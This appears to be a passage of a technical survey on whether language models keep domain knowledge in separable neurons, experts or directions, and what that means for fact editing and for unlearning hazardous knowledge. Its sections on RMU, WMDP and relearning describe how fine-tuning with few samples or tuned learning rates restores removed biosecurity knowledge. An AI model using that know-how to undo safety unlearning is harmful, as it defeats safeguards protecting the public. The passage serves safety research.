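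Overlap was higher within groups than between them in all 24 combinations of model and cut-off. Within-group overlap was five to six times the between-group overlap for the top 1 per cent of neurons, but only 2.5 to 3 times for the top 12.5 per cent. The contrast also weakened with larger sets of neurons in the ordinary models that Han and colleagues studied.

Four of the domains have two formats, so the study can also roughly separate the effect of format from that of domain. The table averages the published values over all models and cut-offs.

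| What differs between the two sets of documents | Neurons shared |
|---|---|
| Only the documents (multiple choice) | 67% |
| Only the documents (free-form text) | 61% |
| The format | 35% |
| The domain (multiple choice) | 21% |
| The domain (free-form text) | 15% |

Changing the domain therefore changed the neurons more than changing the format did, though format also mattered a great deal. The two formats use different sources, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of format. The multiple-choice mathematics group, for example, includes general science questions. The domains are also very different from one another, and one is a language. None is chemistry, geography or history, so the study cannot show whether domains that all involve recalling facts in English would separate this well.

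Vocabulary explains only part of the pattern. Zhou and colleagues repeated the comparison using only the 6 to 11 tokens that appeared in every half of every group. Overlap between groups rose in every model, and in OLMoE it doubled to 48 per cent. But the gap between overlap within groups and overlap between groups was still 74 to 91 per cent of its original size, so the same token activates different neurons depending on the text around it.

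The neurons for a domain are concentrated in certain experts. Zhou and colleagues took the neurons selected for only one group and looked for experts that held more of them than the expert's overall count would predict. On average, 13 to 23 per cent of experts qualified for a given group, and these held 66 to 83 per cent of the neurons exclusive to it. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, these experts made up 40 per cent of the router's choices on text from their own group and 14 per cent on text from other groups. In Qwen1.5, an older model, the figures were 27 and 23 per cent.

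Experts are thus used more for some domains than for others, which helps explain why researchers have disagreed about the same kind of routing data. Routing explains only part of the separation between domains. If the neurons inside each expert ranked in the same order for every domain, two groups in Qwen3-30B-A3B would share about 23 per cent of their top 1 per cent of neurons, but they shared only 9 per cent. Two domains can use the same expert but rely on different neurons within it, so removing the whole expert would damage both.

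Neurons also keep changing after the experts have settled. In OLMoE, the rankings of neurons by importance at the first and last pretraining checkpoints had a correlation of only 0.34. But the separation between domains appeared early, within the first 20 billion tokens of training.

To test whether the models need these neurons, Zhou and colleagues set the top 10 per cent for each group to zero. Without the code neurons, no model scored above 0.4 per cent on either of two programming tests, on which Qwen3-30B-A3B had scored 87 and 88 per cent. Without either set of mathematics neurons, no model scored above 1.1 per cent on school word problems. Removing a random 10 per cent of neurons never lowered a test score by more than 16 points. The effect was smaller for medicine, the closest of the nine groups to a domain of knowledge. Removing either set of medical neurons lowered accuracy on questions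 about medical research by 5 to 38 points in five models. In the sixth, accuracy rose, but only because the model had been answering "maybe" to almost every question and stopped doing so.

Zhou and colleagues tested each ablated model only on the matching domain, so these losses don't show that the damage was selective. Most of the ablated neurons probably also belonged to another group's set, since sets of this size have few exclusive neurons. Without its code neurons, a model may have been unable to write anything coherent. This is plausible, at least for Qwen3-30B-A3B, because removing a random 25 per cent of its neurons as a control also reduced both programming scores to less than 1 per cent.

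### Features and the experts that produce them

Zhuo and colleagues studied features instead of neurons. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about a million features on the output of each of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The output is a weighted sum over experts, and the encoder is linear apart from a constant, so the activity of an active feature $i$ splits exactly into one contribution per expert:

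$$f_i = \sum_{j \in A} g_j \, (w_i \cdot u_j) + b_i$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction that the feature reads and $b_i$ is a constant. Zhuo and colleagues averaged each expert's share of the positive contributions over 1.5 billion tokens, then rescaled the shares to sum to one across the 128 experts. They called an expert dominant for a feature if its share was at least 0.2. In every layer, more than half of the features had exactly one dominant expert, and at least 85 per cent had one or two.

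They then calculated the Jaccard index between the features of every pair of experts, 8,128 pairs per layer. The median was close to 0.0001 in all three layers, and about two in five pairs shared no features. At most 0.57 per cent of pairs had an index above 0.05, and the highest value in any layer was 0.317.

Like Armstrong and colleagues' domain share, this scoring rule makes low overlap likely, because at most five experts can dominate a feature. The average expert in layer 30 dominated about 9,200 features, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap index of about 0.004. The measured mean was 0.0016, below chance.

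Even a fair measurement of zero overlap would not show that experts divide knowledge by domain, because the index compares the features of different experts, not of different domains. Suppose a layer has ten experts, and a model uses 1,000 features for chemistry and a different 1,000 for history. If each expert produces 100 of each, and no two experts produce the same feature, every pair of experts has an index of 0. Yet removing any one expert would take away a tenth of each domain's features. To show that experts divide knowledge by domain, researchers would also need to find that most chemistry features come from a few experts that produce little else.

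Zhuo and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to label the experts in layer 30. The model wrote explanations for up to 2,000 features per expert, summarised the most common words in a short label for each expert, and sorted the 128 labels into 11 groups. Many experts cover areas narrower than a school subject. In the sample for expert 50, 87 per cent of the explanations concerned the programming language Java, compared with 2 per cent for the other experts. One expert specialises in geometry and another in arithmetic and polynomials.

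The labels for this report's three example domains are less tidy:

| Domain | Experts in layer 30 whose labels mention it |
|---|---|
| Chemistry | 6 (chemistry terminology and notation), 84 (food chemistry and nutrition), 95 (chemical and algebraic notation) |
| Geography | 14 (spatial and geographic locations), 89 (history, languages and cultural geography), 93 (physical geography and weather) |
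| History | 89 (history, languages and cultural geography), 125 (legal documents, citations and American history) |

Each domain appears in more than one expert, and expert 89 combines history with geography. Some experts combine topics with no obvious connection, such as algorithms and physical fitness, or Python competitions and *Star Wars*. *RouterInterp* describes similar collections of unrelated topics. Another 36 of the 128 experts belong to groups that are not areas of knowledge, such as punctuation and formatting, or names and identifiers. Computing has 28 experts and mathematics 20, while art appears in a single label. Zhuo and colleagues suggest that the allocation follows the amount of training text in each area, but they cannot check this because the developers of Qwen3 have not published its data mixture.

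Related experts do share more features. Of the 20 pairs with the highest overlap in layer 30, 19 were between experts in the same group, compared with 12.8 per cent of all pairs. But the labels probably make experts look more coherent than they are, because GPT-5.5 was instructed to concentrate on the most frequent words and ignore the rarer ones. The autoencoder also leaves a quarter of the variation in layer 30's output unexplained. Zhuo and colleagues did not remove any experts, so it is unknown whether a model without expert 6 would fail to produce "Au" but still produce "Paris" and "1989".

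### Models built to separate domains

Developers can also assign experts to domains themselves, a division that routers do not learn on their own. An early design, *DEMix Layers* (2021), uses each training document's domain label to send all its tokens to that domain's expert. *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024) trains experts separately on different domains and then combines them under a learned router. The router did not always send text to the expert trained on its domain. It sent one set of mathematics problems mainly to the code and general-purpose experts, and without load balancing it could stop using the code expert, even for code.

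Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, made the separation stricter. They began with a 7-billion-parameter model they had trained on public web text. For each additional dataset, they copied the model's MLP blocks as a new expert and trained only that expert and its entry in the router, which started as an average of vectors representing documents from the dataset. The attention heads and the original blocks stayed fixed, which gave all the new experts a common reference point. Without this coordination, the average score of a four-expert version fell from 46.7 to 38.8. The full model has a public expert and seven others, for news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. It uses four of the eight for each token.

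A developer can remove a dataset's influence by deleting its expert and the matching router entry, because no other part of the model was trained on that dataset. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert, performance on news writing fell and other tasks barely changed. But this is an easy test because the news expert adds little. The public model alone scored 76.0 on news writing, and the full model scored 80.7. Removing the mathematics expert would be more revealing, since the public model scored only 8.2 on mathematics and the full model scored 48.5. Shi and colleagues do not report that result.

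The researchers estimated how much separating the experts reduces performance by comparing the four-expert version with ordinary mixture-of-experts models that they trained on all the data together. The four experts cover public text, mathematics, educational text and code. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in school and university subjects.

| Model | Average | MMLU | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
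| Public model alone | 36.9 | 57.0 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| FlexOlmo, four experts | 47.8 | 59.9 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
| Joint training, same computation, half the data | 46.3 | 57.8 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| Joint training, same data, twice the computation | 51.5 | 63.1 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

With the same amount of computation, separate training did no worse than joint training on average, but it scored about five points lower on code. With the same data, joint training scored 3.7 points higher on average and nearly ten points higher on code, though part of that advantage comes from the extra computation it used. The paper doesn't make these comparisons for the full model with eight experts.

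FlexOlmo separates datasets, but the same knowledge can appear in more than one dataset. If a developer added an expert for chemistry textbooks and later deleted it, the model would lose whatever it had learned only from those books. It could probably still complete "The chemical symbol for gold is", because the public web text also contains that fact. The router also often activates the public expert, whatever the domain of the text, so the model combines general and specialised knowledge on most tokens.

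*Monet* (Park, Ahn and colleagues, 2025) uses about 250,000 tiny experts per layer. Each expert is meant to learn one recognisable thing, as a feature in a sparse autoencoder does. The experts learn during pretraining, which is intended to avoid the loss of performance that comes from adding an autoencoder afterwards. A developer could then remove a capability, such as biology knowledge or Python programming, by switching off the experts associated with it. Because the experts are so small, each domain involves many of them, and researchers have to identify which ones after training, so the choice of scoring method matters, as it does for neurons.

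A third approach moves selected knowledge into new experts that developers can later delete. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) did this with hazardous knowledge and reports that removing those experts barely changed general capability. To match the strongest existing removal methods, however, it added some light training after the deletion, which suggests that some of the knowledge had remained in the rest of the model.

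## What shared circuits mean for editing and removing knowledge

On the modular view, a model stores its knowledge of each domain in a set of units that developers can change without affecting other domains. If so, only the diagonal entries of the damage matrix should be nonzero.

If models store facts and domains in separate circuits, an edit to a single fact should work best in the layer that holds it and leave similar facts unchanged. Removing a whole domain, such as hazardous biology, should leave related domains intact, and the model should need about as much text to relearn the domain as it needed to learn it. If ordinary training already keeps domains apart, forcing them apart should reduce performance very little.

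### Editing a single fact

Meng and colleagues used their causal tracing results to design ROME (rank-one model editing), which changes one matrix in one MLP block. The matrix $W$ turns the activations of the block's neurons, $k$, into the block's output. To make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, ROME takes the activations $k_*$ at the entity's last token and finds an output $v_*$ that leads the model to answer "Rome". It then makes a small change to $W$ so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$. For any other input $k$, the edited matrix gives

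$$W'k = Wk + \frac{k_*^\top C^{-1} k}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*}\,(v_* - Wk_*)$$

where $C$ describes how the neurons' activations vary together over a large sample of text. The fraction is 1 for the Eiffel Tower itself. If it is 0.2 for Notre-Dame, the block's output for Notre-Dame moves by a fifth as much. The side effects at this block therefore depend on how similar two entities look to it, and two facts can share the block without an edit to one disturbing the other.

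Researchers usually measure side effects with a neighbourhood score, which tests the same relation on a similar entity. For example, after an edit that moves Paris to another country, the model should still place Marseille in France. The score does not cover other facts about Paris or facts from other domains, such as chemistry. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* cites work from 2023 in which editing techniques had low specificity. However, a wider change is not always damage. In *Circuit-Diff*, the switch from French to Roman history features may be what a consistent model should do with a tower in Rome.

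Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to choose where to edit. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested that choice in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. For each fact, they traced which MLP layers restored the right answer. They also used ROME to insert a false answer at each of nine layers, and scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the tracing effect and the edit score was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero.

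The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent. ROME averaged more than 96 per cent success at every layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, where its location ought to matter most. Across these, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

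Their explanation is that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so, so an edit in one layer can override what the model has gathered in others. A successful edit is therefore not evidence that the fact was stored in the edited layer. This explanation fits Hochman and colleagues' finding that models often have a second route to the same answer. But the experiment compared only layers, and only for single facts, so it does not show whether chemistry and history use different neurons within a layer.

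*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* finds that component circuits are not specific to a task, and warns that changing a matrix many tasks use may therefore affect all of them. The warning applies more to ablating a block than to ROME, which alters the matrix's output mainly for inputs that resemble the edited one. The effects of many edits to the same matrix could still accumulate.

### Removing a domain after training

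Developers who want to remove a domain of knowledge from a model usually train the finished model further, a process called unlearning. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) introduced the standard test, a set of 4,157 expert-written multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover knowledge close to what someone would need to build a weapon, but leave out the most dangerous details. Unlearning should lower the model's accuracy on them towards 25 per cent, the score from guessing.

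The same project produced the method that later studies most often use for comparison, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). It works as follows:

1. Collect "forget" text, such as research papers on hazardous biology, and "retain" text that represents everything else.
2. Keep a frozen copy of the model, choose a layer, and draw a random direction $u$ of length 1.
3. Train the model so that its activations $h$ in that layer move towards a fixed multiple of $u$ on forget text, but stay close to the frozen copy's activations $h_0$ on retain text:

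$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x_{\text{forget}}) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x_{\text{retain}}) - h_0(x_{\text{retain}}) \rVert^2$$

The later layers then receive roughly the same meaningless vector regardless of the hazardous text's topic. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) and *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) describe this version. The first version instead used a meaningful direction, the difference between the model's activations when a prompt describes it as a novice at a topic and when one describes it as an expert.

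RMU uses training to disturb a model's knowledge of biology without first locating the units involved, so if biology were separate, RMU should be able to disturb it alone. Two decisions in *The WMDP Benchmark* suggest that this is difficult. The researchers had collected harmless biology text as retain text, but unlearning worked better with general Wikipedia articles, because the biology text risked teaching the model what it was supposed to forget. They also chose not to unlearn chemistry, because they were unsure that the safety benefit would outweigh the harm to the model's general abilities.

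Using only general retain text leaves harmless biology unprotected. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured the consequences for three kinds of text: the target text, adjacent text from the same domain that the model should keep, and general text. For each kind, they used the average squared gradient to calculate how sensitive the model's loss is to every parameter, and measured how far that pattern of sensitivity shifted during unlearning. They also measured perplexity, which rises as the model gets worse at predicting the text. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over biology and cybersecurity. Adaptive RMU is a variant of RMU that scales the random target to the size of the original activations.

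| | Target text | Adjacent text | General text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift in sensitivity, RMU | 7.05% | 6.04% | 0.24% |
| Shift in sensitivity, adaptive RMU | 6.43% | 6.62% | 0.50% |
| Perplexity after RMU, relative to the original | about 10,000 times | about 100 times | unchanged |

RMU changed the model's response to adjacent text almost as much as its response to the target, and the confidence intervals for the two shifts overlap. A shift in sensitivity does not prove that the model lost knowledge, but perplexity on the adjacent text rose a hundredfold, which means that the model can no longer process that text normally. General text was unaffected, which is the easiest result to achieve because it consists of Wikipedia articles like those that RMU normally protects. The removal would have looked clean in an evaluation with only target and general text. Ataee and Triantafillou tested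 12 methods on four models, and each method's pattern of damage varied with the model and the benchmark. Three methods barely shifted the sensitivities in Llama 3.1 8B for any kind of text.

The removed knowledge also comes back quickly. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) used negative preference optimisation, which trains a model to treat the text it should forget as a bad answer, on the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr. Accuracy on the biosecurity questions rose from 26 per cent after unlearning to 51 per cent after three passes of fine-tuning on some of that text. With 60 samples of the text, it reached 63 per cent. Sixty samples can hardly teach a model a whole field, so most of the knowledge must have survived the unlearning. The paper's own method kept accuracy at 26 per cent through the same three passes, so a model can be made to resist this particular attack.

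*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026) found that none of the established methods it evaluated could prevent relearning once the attacker had tried enough learning rates. It fine-tuned unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B on 1,020 biosecurity questions and tested them on 255 others. Some of the improvement on the test questions could come from facts that the two sets share.

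Unlearning removes more neighbouring knowledge, and less of the target knowledge, than the modular view predicts. Separate biology units could still exist, because a crude method could miss them. RMU scrambles the input to later layers and may leave most of the stored facts in place.

### Training a model to keep a domain apart

Another approach is to decide before training where a domain's knowledge should go. During training, a model predicts some text, and an algorithm works backwards through the network to calculate how each parameter should change. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) blocks part of that backward signal, depending on the text, so that only a chosen region of the network learns from that text. The whole network is still used to make the prediction. Developers can later delete the chosen region.

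In a small demonstration, Cloud and colleagues trained a model to predict the word "California" through a single entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. Related words that they had not routed there, such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", also became associated with that entry, an effect they call absorption. Once a region has learned something useful for related text, it contributes to predictions on that text too, so there is less pressure on the rest of the network to learn the same thing.

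Cloud and colleagues then tried to remove virology knowledge from a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They routed 20 tokens, including "virus", "genome" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers, and deleted those neurons after training. The loss rose by 1.69 nats on hazardous biology text and 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the deletion alone was not selective. They then trained the model briefly on web text to repair it, and on two biology examples to see whether the knowledge would return. Afterwards, the loss on biology text was still 0.18 nats above its original value, compared with 0.03 for web text.

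*Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports a similar problem with using masked gradients to confine memorised passages to certain neurons. The model performed worse than an ordinary one even before the researchers removed those neurons, and removing them made it worse still. Both results suggest that the rest of a network can come to depend on a region meant to be separate.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, address this with selective gradient masking, which also trains the model to work without the reserved region. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. The treatment depends on the label of each article:

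| Type of article | Parts active during prediction | Parts that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Biology (3.7% of the text) | The whole model | Only the reserved parts |
| A random 10% of the other articles | Everything except the reserved parts | Everything except the reserved parts |
| The remaining 90% of the other articles | The whole model | The whole model |

After training, the researchers set the parts of the model reserved for biology to zero. They compared this masked model with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter left out biology articles, and the strict filter also left out articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The masked model had a higher loss on biology than either, probably because articles on medicine and chemistry also contain biology. Gradients in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories support this explanation, since unlabelled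 Spanish text mostly adjusted the parts reserved for Spanish, although nothing forced it to.

The masked model took 350 steps of fine-tuning to relearn biology, the same as the strictly filtered model. The weakly filtered model took 325 steps, and a model unlearned with RMU took 50. Part of the masked model's robustness comes from its somewhat lower general ability. When Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weakly filtered model of equal general ability, the two relearned at a similar rate in the later stages.

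On general knowledge, the masked model did only about as well as an ordinary model trained with 5 per cent less computation (6 per cent by another figure in the same paper). On medicine, chemistry and the environment, its performance fell more than the weakly filtered model's but less than the strictly filtered model's. Shilov and colleagues measured only loss, because models this small cannot answer questions like those in the WMDP benchmark.

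*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) scaled up the idea with a method called GRAM. Each layer has a core MLP block that is always active and a small extra block for each restricted domain. Labels, rather than a learned router, determine which extra block is active. Text from a restricted domain always trains its own block but trains the core only some of the time, which was half the time in the main experiment with an 800-million-parameter model. Training the core more often makes the model better at the domain but leaves more knowledge of the domain in the model after a developer removes the block.

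The compute ratio measures performance as the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same loss. In a 26-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, GRAM scored 0.95 on topics whose block was active and 0.94 on the core text, compared with 0.96 for both in models trained on filtered data. On one topic whose block had been removed, GRAM scored 0.61, while a model trained without stories on that topic scored 0.65. The filtered model could still predict those stories as well as an ordinary model 65 per cent of the way through training, because they mostly use the same English and the same kind of plot as the stories it had read.

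The main experiment restricted virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM's results were again close to those of filtering, and it required training one model instead of five, with up to 10 per cent more active parameters in the MLP layers. The unlearning method that Roland and colleagues tested for comparison lost most of its effect after fine-tuning on about half a million tokens. When only half the training data had labels, GRAM's ratio on removed domains was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for filtering, which leaves every unlabelled virology paper in the training data.

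In models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the ratio on removed domains fell as model size increased. Roland and colleagues suggest that small models mostly learn general language from any text, while larger ones learn more that is specific to a domain. If so, separation should become easier as models grow, at least for specialised fields like these. They acknowledge that clean separation may be impossible for capabilities that overlap heavily, and have not tested how later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, affects it.

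These experiments show that developers can impose much of the separation that unlearning methods fail to find after training, but they do not rule out that ordinary training produces some separation too. Absorption suggests that a network readily groups related knowledge once something starts the process, and ordinary models may group it too loosely for anyone to remove one domain cleanly. Researchers could measure the difference by training the same model with and without masking, then comparing the effects of deleting the reserved neurons from the masked model with those of deleting the same number of biology neurons found after training in the ordinary model.

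### Separate directions and useful reuse

Developers may not need separate neurons to control a domain separately. Suppose that a layer has two neurons, and that its activations point along $(1, 1)$ for chemistry and along $(1, -1)$ for history. Both neurons matter equally to both domains, so ablating either one damages both. But the two directions are at right angles, and subtracting one leaves the other untouched. In general, removing a direction $v$ of length 1 changes the activations $h$ to

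$$h' = h - (h \cdot v)\,v$$

If the history direction has a cosine similarity of $c$ with the chemistry direction, removing the chemistry direction also removes a fraction $c^2$ of the history direction's squared length. That fraction is 0 when $c$ is 0, 9 per cent when $c$ is 0.3, and 64 per cent when $c$ is 0.8. This overlap could explain why Armstrong and colleagues found academic domains readable but not cleanly separable by neuron. However, a probe may read a direction that the model does not use.

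*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (2026) offers some evidence that directions can be separable. Its method leaves Zephyr's weights unchanged and redirects its activations away from those typical of hazardous cybersecurity text. Accuracy on the cybersecurity questions fell from 43.10 to 26.47 per cent, close to guessing, while accuracy on the general exam MMLU fell only from 58.90 to 58.05. But MMLU covers 57 subjects, and if they counted equally, a loss of 48 points in just one, such as computer security, could account for that small drop. Anyone who can run the model without the redirection can also still access the knowledge, because the weights are unchanged. Separable directions would therefore help a company that controls access to its model more than one that publishes the weights.

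Unlearning can also use directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) holds the activity of chosen features at a fixed value, partly because RMU's weight changes are hard to interpret. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) treats knowledge as lying in overlapping subspaces, so that $c$ is rarely 0, and argues that unlearning should therefore disturb some features more than others.

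Complete separation may also be undesirable. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* suggests, but does not test, that models generalise partly because they reuse the same operations in new settings. If so, shared circuits are a useful result of training rather than a failure to organise knowledge. Cloud and colleagues note that the knowledge itself overlaps too. Much of what someone would need to know to build a biological weapon is ordinary biology, so removing the weapons knowledge necessarily removes some ordinary biology.

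The filtered Wikipedia models give an idea of how far such sharing extends. Leaving out the biology articles made the model worse at medicine, chemistry and the environment, even though more of its training was on those subjects. No choice of units could have prevented that loss, because the model had never learned the biology that would have helped. But the same model did slightly better than one trained on everything on articles about culture, geography, history and society, where the extra training helped more than any biology would have.
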